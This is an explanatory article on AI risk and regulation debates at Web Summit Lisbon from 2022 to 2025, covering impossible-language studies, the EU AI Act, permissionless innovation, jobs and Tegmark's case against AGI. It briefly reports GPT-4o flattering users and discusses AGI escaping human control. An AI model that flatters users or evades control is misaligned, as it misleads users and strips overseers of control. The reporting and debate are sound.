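# AI risk and regulation debates at Web Summit Lisbon, 2022 to 2025

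## The conference, and the 2022 debate on whether language models understand anything

Web Summit is a technology conference that moved from Dublin to Lisbon in 2016 and takes place there each November. Start-ups go to find investors, while company executives, politicians, academics and celebrities go to speak. The organisers reported 71,033 attendees and 1,050 speakers in 2022, according to Invezz's *Daily highlights and impressions of Web Summit 2022*, an attendee's report. The organisers, a private company, choose who speaks, so a session is closer to a staged argument before a trade audience than to a scientific meeting.

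Speakers who disagree about AI at Web Summit often have different dangers in mind. Near-term harms, such as bias, false information, surveillance and worse working conditions, come from AI that is already in use or soon will be. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The 2022 debate dealt with near-term harms; existential risk became prominent later, with the physicist Max Tegmark's warnings.

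The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal in 2022 and became law in 2024. Its requirements depend on risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and exam marking, are subject to strict requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed, and most other software faces no new requirements. Separate rules cover foundation models, which companies train for general use and others use to build applications. The Act calls them general-purpose AI models and places more duties on the makers of the most capable ones.

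The surviving records of the sessions are uneven. They include videos, session listings, organisers' posts, press reports, attendees' blogs and, for 2025, summaries that Web Summit generated with AI. The course directory Class Central has a listing for the 2022 debate, *Debunking the Great AI Lie*, that points to an official 32-minute video.

### The session of 4 November 2022

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, opened the final day by attacking surveillance as the industry's business model. Later, Jeremy Kahn, AI editor of *Fortune*, moderated "Debunking the great AI lie". The linguist Noam Chomsky, then 93, appeared by video link, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, joined on stage. They discussed large language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.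 The best-known example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public about four weeks later, on 30 November.

The soundest account is the moderator's newsletter, Kahn (2022), *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI*, which appeared on 8 November, before ChatGPT's release. In Web Summit's later post, *Playing with fancy toys*, Taylor quotes both speakers at some length but mixes the session with discussion of ChatGPT as though they belonged together. Taylor also says that ChatGPT encouraged a supposed patient to commit suicide in a recent test, but the French start-up Nabla ran that test in 2020, on GPT-3.

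Chomsky's case rests on a distinction between engineering, which is making useful things, and science, which is trying to find out what the world is like. Taylor quotes Chomsky as saying that "these systems are good engineering, but they're not good science". Chomsky, who is hard of hearing, was glad of live transcription. Kahn reports that Chomsky compared the systems to a snowplow, which is fine for clearing a street after a blizzard but is not a piece of research. Chomsky was ruder about GPT itself, seeing little point to it beyond helping students to cheat and saying it made "no scientific contribution".

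The reason lies in Chomsky's theory of language. Children learn to speak quickly and from little evidence. Chomsky's explanation is that they are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that limits which languages a person can acquire. If he is right, people cannot acquire some conceivable languages, such as one that marks negation by counting words from the start of the sentence. A system that learned such languages as easily as English would not answer the main question, which is why human languages have the form they do.

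Kahn does not mention this argument. The best evidence that Chomsky made it on the day is *Too much AI Today* (JV, 2022), a blog post from 26 November, before ChatGPT was released, which transcribes the passage. Chomsky said that the systems find regularities in huge amounts of text but do equally well or better with "data that violates all the principles of language and cognition", and "so they're just telling us nothing". Chomsky compared them to a "souped-up periodic table", presumably meaning one that also includes elements that cannot exist. Invezz reports the same point in another form, that a system that is too weak can be given another trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but one that is too strong cannot be fixed. Later readers have misunderstood "too strong". For example, *My Favourite Photo of Noam Chomsky and Where He Stands* (Farouk, 2025) takes it to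 mean that models sound too confident, but the transcript shows that Chomsky meant they accept data they should reject.

### Do models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones?

Hardly anyone had tested the claim at the time. When Chomsky and two co-authors repeated it in the *New York Times* in March 2023, they could point to only one experimental paper, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, from 2020. That paper used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind GPT.

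Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran the test on a transformer. They altered every sentence in a corpus of English by rule. Some versions shuffled the words, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on sentence length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural four words later, so that a learner had to count. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch five times on each version, with different random seeds, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The models trained on unaltered English reached the lowest perplexities soonest. Random shuffles were hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles.

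So the claim of "equal facility" failed, at least for that model and those languages. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the model's difficulty with shuffled languages is no sign of a human-like bias, because a random shuffle has no structure for anyone to learn and a shuffle that changes with sentence length amounts to many languages at once. For them, the important result is that the model had almost no trouble with several other impossible languages, including the partly reversed one. They consider a model that can learn languages people cannot to be a poor theory of how people learn language.

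Wider tests have mostly supported their side. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the method in nine languages, including Finnish and Hebrew. They found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions of a language equally easily, and sometimes did better on the impossible one. They also compared how much scores varied between languages with how much they varied between versions of one language. Italian's scores were closer to those of its impossible variants than to Russian's, so the scores did not separate the possible languages as a group from the impossible ones.

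*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2, which dates from 2019, with much larger models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that size matters. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on the altered language than on its unaltered control.

| Alteration of English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
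|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Even-numbered words first, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

When the altered English follows a rule, the gap shrinks as models grow. The random shuffle is the only exception, and its gap widens with size within each of the two larger model families. These results seem to support Chomsky. The major caveat is that Llama and Qwen had already been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered English. A model that already knows English can learn to decode a scrambled version, whereas an infant or an untrained network would have to learn it from scratch.

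How hard a language is also depends on what one measures. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages in which the nearest symbols don't help predict the next one. The mutual information between a symbol and the *n* symbols before it is zero for every *n* up to *k*, and they raised *k* from 1 to 8. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score every time, but it took longer to get there than on control languages made of the same material, and longer still as *k* rose. So the model does prefer nearby connections, as human languages do, but here the preference showed only in how fast it learned.

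Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in which volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. If ease of learning impossible languages disqualifies a model, it would seem to disqualify people too. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite purpose, because the volunteers' brains handled the impossible rules in different regions. Both camps have a stake in the dispute, because Futrell and Mahowald co-wrote the 2024 study and Bowers and Mitchell wrote the one that Chomsky relied on.

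Chomsky was therefore wrong to suggest that models learn anything with equal ease, and closer to right about languages with a consistent rule, especially for large models. His further conclusion that models are "telling us nothing" is the weakest part of his argument. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using the mismatches between models and people. For example, transformers have something like perfect memory over long stretches of text. Researchers cannot raise children on an impossible language, but they can reduce a model's memory. If the model then struggles with the languages people cannot learn, they have a hypothesis about human memory to test.

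### A theory of the mind, or a tool for science

None of this settles whether the models understand what they write. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, thinks they do. Farouk summarises a February 2024 lecture in which Hinton explained why. A network turns each word into numerical features, which nobody programs in, and predicts the next word from how those features interact. A tiny model that Hinton built in 1985, with six features per word, learned nationality and generation by itself from facts about two families. Hinton thinks people understand sentences in much the same way, though he grants that the answer depends on how high a standard one sets for understanding. Futrell and Mahowald are more cautious about the similarity to people, but they find it hard to maintain that today's leading models understand no language at all.

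That seems right as a description of what the models can do, but it does not answer Chomsky. A machine might understand English in a way so unlike ours that it explains nothing about how a child does. Hinton's claim that machines and people understand language in similar ways would answer Chomsky, but it is harder to show.

"No scientific contribution" can also mean that the systems produce no science, which is no longer true. Chomsky may not have meant anything so broad. Anonymous notes on the video, *Debunking the Great AI Lie*, list telescopes and protein folding among the examples of useful engineering, though the notes were probably written by summarising software and are weak evidence for exact wording. In December 2026, Radar Digital reported, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of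 AI agents produced the proof under a mathematician's guidance. It is a contribution to science in any ordinary sense. It shows very little about how mathematicians think, and on that narrower point Chomsky's distinction still holds. The telescope is a better comparison than the snowplow, since astronomers learn about the world by using one.

### The red cube and the blue cube

Marcus doubted even the engineering, telling the audience that people build meanings out of the order of words and that these systems do not grasp how the two are related. Kahn gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it was almost as likely to put them side by side or put the blue one on top. It also sometimes drew a man chasing a woman when asked for a woman chasing a man. The missing ability is compositionality, which means working out the meaning of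 a whole from its parts and their arrangement.

This description was accurate in 2022. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had reported the problem that April in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), and credited OpenAI's researchers with discussing it first. In August, *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) found that DALL-E 2's pictures of very simple relations fell far short of what people would accept as correct.

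It was unclear whether the fault was fundamental. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI would master such prompts within three years, and later declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Astral Codex Ten. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his conclusion. Marcus objected that companies can train on any prompt that has circulated in public, and that GPT-4o still failed four times out of four on a new one, a line of five characters that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

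Later measurements support part of each position. On GenEval, a standard test that includes placing one object beside or above another, the best overall score has risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 0.85 on the position questions alone, compared with 0.22 and 0.34 for two well-known older models, so the problem is largely solved for two cubes. Under the stricter marking in *SANEval* (2026), six image models scored between 0.55 and 0.63 at giving objects the right colours, and between 0.25 and 0.52 when the prompt named more than ten objects.

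*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested the limits of image generation with 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. The best image generator met every condition in 23.9% of the tasks that could be marked. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw the picture, managed 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive. The test was designed to produce low scores, and few people need images like these. Still, Marcus's forecast for 2027 looks safe so far. The drawing program's success also gives some support to his long-held view that AI should combine neural networks with explicit symbols, although in this case a neural network wrote the symbols.

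### Marcus's three worries, and a prediction

The first worry was bias. Marcus said that models absorb prejudice from their training text and will reproduce it, perhaps in ways nobody fully understands. Research had already established that models reproduce prejudice. Kahn mentions GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence, which Abubakar Abid and colleagues at Stanford had measured in 2021. They found that 66 of 100 continuations of a sentence about two Muslims were violent.

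Marcus predicted that troll farms would be able to produce so much misinformation, so cheaply, that the result would be "devastating to the democratic process". Taylor reports that he expected this within "the next couple of years". The 2024 elections are therefore a fair test of the forecast, and they do not support it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found no intent to deceive in half of the cases they examined, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but warned that data on voters' behaviour were too thin to be sure. Marcus was right about cost and volume, but nobody has shown that the misinformation damaged democracy as he predicted. That may change as video tools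 become better and cheaper.

The last worry was wasted effort. In Marcus's view, money and talent were going into ever larger models when they should have gone into research on human thought, and the models were "sucking the oxygen away from cognitive science". No one can know what would have happened if the billions had gone elsewhere, but language models have been of some use to the study of language. Futrell and Mahowald's original article on them drew 25 commentaries from linguists, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, several of them hostile. According to the anonymous notes, one of the speakers also dismissed GPT-3 as a technology that would not last long, like earlier fads such as expert systems, but four years later its successors dominate the field.

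Marcus also predicted that 2023 would bring the first death due to one of these systems. In Taylor's account, he predicted a suicide; in the notes, the prediction is broader, covering any death that follows from bad advice or from falling in love with the system. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai, and that his widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. The case closely fits the prediction in date and kind, but the newspaper report cannot establish that the chatbot caused the death, since the man was already in great distress about climate change. American families have since sued Character.AI, in 2024, and OpenAI, in 2025, over the suicides of teenagers.

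## The 2023 debate on whether AI should need permission before release

Web Summit 2023, the first since the release of ChatGPT, opened on 13 November. Three days earlier, talks in Brussels on the AI Act had broken down because negotiators could not agree on what a company should have to do before releasing a foundation model. In Lisbon, Andrew McAfee, a principal research scientist at MIT, argued that innovators should generally not have to ask permission.

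### The deadlock in Brussels

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained no rules for foundation models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all of them. By late October, negotiators were close to a two-tier compromise, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Every developer would have to document its model and show that it respected copyright, and developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

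Then France and Germany, with Italy's support, turned against the plan. Parliament's negotiators left the 10 November meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the law a 10% chance at most.

The three governments objected in a joint paper on 18 November, arguing that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They wanted the law to regulate uses and leave the models to a code of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the code would have required a technical sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Companies would have faced sanctions only after repeated breaches. There was also a commercial motive, since France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha feared that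 binding rules would hold them back against American and Chinese rivals. "This is a declaration of war," an official of the Parliament told Euractiv (2023).

Jascha Bareis argued against the three governments in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A flaw in a foundation model spreads to every application built on it, including those used in hospitals, schools and credit checks. If the law covers only the applications, the cost of compliance moves from a few rich companies to the thousands of small firms and public bodies that use their models. Bareis wanted the models regulated "before they enter society". He overstated one point by saying the code would have no sanctions at all, but his argument about cost is good, because a small firm cannot easily check how someone else trained a model.

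Parliament got most of what it wanted in the deal of 8 December. The deal set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations used in total to train a model. Agence Europe reported that makers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, attack them themselves to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents to the Commission. Makers of models below it mainly have to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and summarise their training material. Open-source models are exempt from most of these requirements unless they pose a systemic risk. The deal kept the codes that Paris, Berlin and Rome wanted, but as a way for companies to comply with the law rather than a replacement for it.

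### Who was on stage

None of the people negotiating the law appear in the organisers' highlights or the press reports from Lisbon. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragos Tudorache, spoke at IAPP's congress in Brussels that week. The European Union sent its digital funding agency, HaDEA, whose *Web Summit 2023* (2023) advertises a workshop on applying for grants.

The large American companies were mostly missing too, for a reason unrelated to AI. In October Paddy Cosgrave, who had founded Web Summit and run it since 2009, criticised Western governments on X for their response to the war between Israel and Hamas, and wrote that war crimes were war crimes even when allies committed them. Amazon, Meta, Google and Intel withdrew, as did the Israeli government. Google had been a listed partner of the event, and Siemens also pulled out (Bergen, *Google and Meta join growing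 list of companies quitting Europe’s biggest tech*, 2023). Cosgrave apologised, then resigned on 21 October "with immediate effect", according to Axios' *Web Summit CEO Paddy Cosgrave resigns after Israel-Hamas war comments* (2023). Katherine Maher, a former head of the foundation behind Wikipedia, took over.

Attendance was almost unchanged at 70,236, but the number of speakers fell from 1,050 to 806. TechRadar's *2023 Lisbon Web Summit* (2023) reports that some panels were moved or cancelled with little warning. Aptus.AI, an exhibiting start-up that sells software for analysing regulation, complains in *Highlights from Web Summit 2023* (2023) that several AI panels were too general to be useful, and names McAfee's talk as one of the exceptions.

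Microsoft took part, but its Centre Stage speaker was its chief sustainability officer, who talked about climate change. The published accounts mention no executive in charge of a leading AI model, though they may be incomplete, since there were 806 speakers. So the best-known speakers on AI were mostly critics of the big companies, such as Meredith Whittaker of Signal, along with investors, start-up founders and academics.

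### McAfee's case against asking first

McAfee spoke alone on Centre Stage on 14 November. Web Summit listed the talk as *How do we regulate AI?* and said it would cover how AI "can (and should) be regulated". He argued that regulators should mostly wait. Only a few sentences of the talk survive in attendees' reports, but McAfee had explained his position at length in a 2021 interview after speaking at the German conference DLD.

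DLD's *We're Not Using Our Best Weapons To Fight Global Warming* gives McAfee's definitions. Under permissionless innovation, people release a technology first and society deals with the harms if they arise. Under upstream governance, somebody tries to identify all the important harms and deal with them before release. He described these as two ends of a spectrum and placed himself "very far over on the permissionless side".

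McAfee began his argument in Lisbon by calling innovation "a fairly unpredictable, decentralized activity", according to the web-hosting company Papaki's *Web Summit 2023* (2023). If nobody can tell who will have the next good idea, or what people will do with it, a gatekeeper has little basis for deciding what to let through. Each condition also discourages some people from trying. McAfee concluded that anyone who chooses more upstream governance should expect less innovation. A Brazilian report, Ideal and Aberje's *A era da IA e da governança* (2023), gives the example that Steve Jobs did not ask permission to put a camera in a phone. The report names no speaker, but the example probably comes from this talk.

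McAfee's main example in 2021 was the draft AI Act, which classed AI that assesses students as high-risk. He pointed out that this could include the language-learning app Duolingo because it tests people's English, and he could not see why using AI for a language test should trigger a set of legal requirements. In a *Financial Times* article, which MIT News excerpts, he added that such rules restrict innovation to "those who can afford high upfront costs", and that slower growth and fewer local success stories are also risks.

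McAfee's best-known device is to replace the word "AI" with "spreadsheet". Complicated spreadsheets are powerful and widely used, and it can be as hard to see why one gave a particular answer as it is with AI, yet nobody has to satisfy a regulator before releasing one.

The comparison is an argument against rules based on how opaque a technology is, but the Act's high-risk category depends on what people use the technology for. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set A-level grades. The formula was not opaque, but it lowered nearly two in five of the grades that teachers had proposed. After protests, the government dropped it within four days. McAfee could fairly reply that the problem was corrected quickly after release. But some students had already lost university places, and testing the results for fairness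 beforehand might have spared them. The December 2023 deal partly met his complaint by letting suppliers in the high-risk areas gain an exemption if they show that their system poses no significant risk.

McAfee told DLD that there will be harms under his approach and that governments will be slow to catch up with them. But he doubts that any group of people can do upstream governance well. He still accepts it for some things, including new medicines and polluting factories.

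### Can anyone correct the harm afterwards?

McAfee's concession about medicines shows the limits of his argument. Patients cannot judge a new drug for themselves, and the damage may be permanent by the time anyone notices it. Waiting for harms to appear makes sense when they are small, visible and reversible, so his argument depends on AI being more like a spreadsheet than a drug. Max Tegmark also compared AI with medicines at later editions, to argue for the opposite conclusion.

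Albert Wenger, managing partner of the New York venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, thought that AI was becoming too powerful for permissionless innovation. Taylor (2023), in *The problem isn’t AI; it’s us*, quotes him as calling it "faulty" to suppose that "full 'permissionless innovation'" could extend to "even more powerful technology". Wenger was talking about Marc Andreessen, a fellow investor who had been urging the industry to "Build! Build! Build!", although Papaki presents the remark as the other side of McAfee's case. Wenger was not hostile to AI, and he disliked people treating the argument as "a soccer match". He and McAfee both accept that some technologies should have to meet conditions before release, but they disagree about whether AI is, or soon will be, one of them.

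The answer seems to depend on how a company releases a model and what people can do with it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. This is the kind of correction McAfee has in mind. A company can't do the same with copies of a model that people have downloaded. Meta released its first LLaMA model for approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week someone had posted it online, and Meta could not recall the copies.

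Some harms are permanent even if the company can switch off the model. When the EU reached its deal in December, the Associated Press reported that researchers feared foundation models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons (*EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*, Arab News, 2023). Withdrawing a model after an epidemic has started would not stop the epidemic. McAfee's alternative, learning from mistakes, is of little use when the first mistake is a catastrophe, though his doubts about foresight still apply, because regulators may test for the wrong dangers.

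People can also lose control of a technology gradually. The British academic David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, they may depend on it. McAfee stresses the early ignorance and Wenger the power that comes later, and both are real problems.

The December deal is closer to Wenger's position because its heaviest duties fall on the most powerful models, but it does not require permission in the ordinary sense. According to Reuters, in *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, makers must meet transparency obligations before they put a model on the market, but no regulator has to approve it first. If the main concern is whether harm can be undone, the lighter treatment of open-source models looks odd, since those are the hardest to withdraw.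 However, they lose this exemption once they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

### Personal data inside a model

Chelsea Manning, the former American soldier who leaked military documents in 2010 and now advises the privacy company Nym, gave an example of a harm that is already hard to correct. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. This is simple enough in a database, but a language model has no separate entry to delete. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers, and what the model has learned about a person is spread among them. Once the data are in the model, Manning said, "the artefacts of it being in there are going to stay".

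A developer can train the model again without the data, which is expensive, or block it from giving certain answers, which leaves the information in the model. Researchers have tried to develop cheaper ways to remove information, known as unlearning. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several of these methods by training the treated models on some of the facts that were meant to be removed. The models then recovered most of their accuracy on the other facts, which were not in that training. Manning's claim has therefore held up well, at least for methods short of full retraining.

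Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, said on the opening night that he was happy for language models to use the encyclopaedia because it is a better source than "Elon Musk's Twitter". Wikipedia's contributors publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse their work, but people whose names and addresses appear in a training set have usually not agreed to the reuse of that information.

Brittany Kaiser, who had exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, argues in TechRadar's *AI regulation* (2023) that the United States should pass a federal data protection law before it tries to regulate AI. Kaiser reasons that AI is an advanced use of data and the country has not settled the rules for basic uses. Such a law would also apply before a model is released, but it would regulate the data used to build the model instead of the finished model. It would do nothing about dangerous abilities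 that a model acquires from lawful data.

Ideal and Aberje record a blunter view, again without naming the speaker, that anyone who wants permissionless innovation must give up privacy because the two are incompatible in the long run. Wenger had made a similar argument in his book *The World After Capital*, so he may have been the speaker. If so, he was pointing out what permissionless innovation would require, not recommending it.

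### Does AI replace workers or give employers an excuse?

Whittaker's objection was mainly about how employers use AI, rather than its release. She said they were using it as "a pretext to degrade the working conditions" of the people who manage the systems, and cited Uber and other gig work as examples. She held employers responsible for this decision, saying "AI isn't doing this." She also said the claim that AI replaces workers had "not been borne out" and distracted politicians from the spread of insecure employment.

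According to TechRadar's photo captions, Whittaker was on stage that day with Veena Dubal, a law professor whose research explains how ride-hailing companies collect data on each driver and use software to set individual pay. Two drivers can earn different amounts for the same work, and neither can find out why. An approval process for AI models would not prevent this, because an employer can do it with a model that has passed every safety test. Addressing Whittaker's complaint would require stronger labour law, whichever side wins the argument between McAfee and Wenger.

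Two Portuguese entrepreneurs had been much more optimistic the night before. Cristina Fonseca, managing partner of the investment firm Indico Capital Partners, accepted that AI would automate much of today's work, but both she and Vasco Pedro, chief executive of the translation company Unbabel, expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed. Pedro argued that AI would create wealth, which is "always good for jobs", and that GDP growth had always brought more of them, according to Web Summit's *Highlights from Opening Night of Web Summit 2023*.

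That claim is historically wrong. The American economy began growing again at the end of 2001, but the number of jobs kept falling until the summer of 2003. Growth and employment have usually risen together over decades, which is a better argument for his view but doesn't guarantee that they will do so with a technology designed to do the work itself.

In their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This supports Whittaker's scepticism about replacement, but gives no sign of the boom that Pedro and Fonseca expected.

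Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Second Machine Age* with McAfee, found more worrying evidence in American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, his paper with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline, and the losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. AI may not be the whole cause, because interest rates began rising and technology hiring slumped at about the same time, though the researchers tried to account for problems at particular firms. If they are right, Whittaker was too quick to dismiss the risk of AI replacing workers, at least those starting out.

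Her claim about working conditions is harder to test, because official statistics measure the number of jobs better than their quality. Translators, whose work Pedro's company was helping to automate, provide some support. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of responding translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. The true shares may be lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. But translators reported both replacement and worse pay, which suggests that Whittaker distinguished too sharply between the two.

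The payroll data stop in the summer of 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since. In March 2026, McAfee was still stressing how slowly businesses adopt new technology, on a podcast with Lindsey (2026), *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee*. He described the spread of AI into office work as a tortuous process of trial and error. If he is right, employment figures will lag well behind what the models can do, and the small effects in Denmark are weak evidence of how large the change will eventually be.

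## The 2024 and 2025 debates on whether to build AGI

The 2023 debate in Lisbon was about the conditions for releasing AI. In 2024 Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, asked whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned since 2014 against extreme risks from technology.

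The 2024 debate is fairly well documented. Several reporters covered Tegmark's appearances, the institute lists a recording of the main talk as Tegmark (2024), *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI*, and he had published a written version of the argument that October. The main source for 2025 is one of Web Summit's AI-generated summaries, so its wording may not be Tegmark's.

### The opening night, 11 November 2024

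Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, moderated a conversation between Tegmark and Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share open-source AI models. Thompson asked how America should respond to China's progress. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, Tegmark replied that the two countries were in a "suicide race", in which whoever got AGI first would lose control of it and "ruin it for everyone". AFP's *Pharrell Williams kicks off Web Summit tech event* (2024) also reports the phrase.

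Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes. The essay replies to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Tegmark thinks this would push China to race as well, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

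The argument depends on how likely the first builder is to lose control. One reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong suggested that Amodei might fear permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. Tegmark answered that it would still be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. That follows if loss of control is likely, as he believes. But someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a lasting dictatorship if China wins could reasonably prefer to race.

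Wolf did not take up this argument. He complained that people imagine either killer robots or a world in which everyone loves each other, and said he expected AI to be "a lot like the internet", present everywhere. Tegmark, in an interview with Davies at the event (*Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*), defined AGI as AI that can do all human jobs and said it would be "a new species", not a technology like steam engines or the internet. Wolf's comparison fits the AI of 2024 well, but it holds for later AI only if that AI is the same kind of technology.

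Wolf made a better point at Davos two months later. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* reports that he described AI's abilities as a spectrum with no single threshold. If he is right, it is hard to say at what level of ability a ban on AGI should begin.

Wolf also defended open-source models, which matter to this debate because nobody can recall the copies once they are released. He told Web Summit that all the misuse of AI, including deepfakes, was "done with closed-source models" (S&P Global, 2024). That was wrong, since many people who make sexual deepfakes use open tools such as Stable Diffusion and DeepFaceLab.

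### Unnecessary, undesirable and preventable

Tegmark gave his own talk the next day. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, the fullest report of the talk, gives his thesis that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

Tegmark argued that AGI is unnecessary because "tool AI" can provide nearly everything people want. *The Hopium Wars* defines this as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". His examples include self-driving cars and the AI whose potential in medicine had just been recognized with a Nobel Prize. If safe AGI takes another couple of decades, he thinks it will be worth waiting for. He gives no figures for the harm this delay might cause, and people whose illnesses tool AI fails to cure in that time might disagree with him.

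Tegmark considers AGI undesirable because machines smarter than people would take control, and he sees no evidence that anyone could prevent it. He adds in his essay that companies mostly train their models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. In Lisbon, he asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many hands went up. Nobody raised a hand when he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it. The second question was loaded, because few supporters of AGI would describe their aim that way. Tegmark named two people whose views come close to that description, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who sees AI as the next step in evolution, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called it "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable".

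Tegmark pointed to medicines and human cloning as evidence that AGI is preventable. Drug companies must meet legal safety standards, and they still produce new drugs. Countries have banned human cloning without giving up vaccines. The essay proposes numerical standards for AGI, which the company would have to show it meets, like the requirement that jet engines have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of flight. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for AGI, so the standard would amount to a ban for now, as Tegmark intends.

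Even McAfee made an exception for medicines. The comparison with cloning is weaker, because cloning a person has little commercial value, whereas each step towards AGI produces something companies can sell. Bans also fail occasionally. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. That breach affected a few children, and the system recovered. By Tegmark's own account, a single breach of an AGI ban could end humanity, so the ban would have to be much more reliable than the ones he cites.

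### Programs that come with a proof

Tegmark's technical proposal would let people benefit from a powerful AI that they do not trust. A person writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. The AI writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. A much simpler program, the proof checker, then checks each step of the proof. Nobody has to understand the program or the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark compared this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

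*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, includes a small example of adding two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the smallest place first, so [1, 1] means 1 + 2 = 3 and [1, 0, 1] means 1 + 4 = 5. The specification requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the two inputs. For these inputs, [0, 0, 0, 1], which is 8, would be a correct answer.

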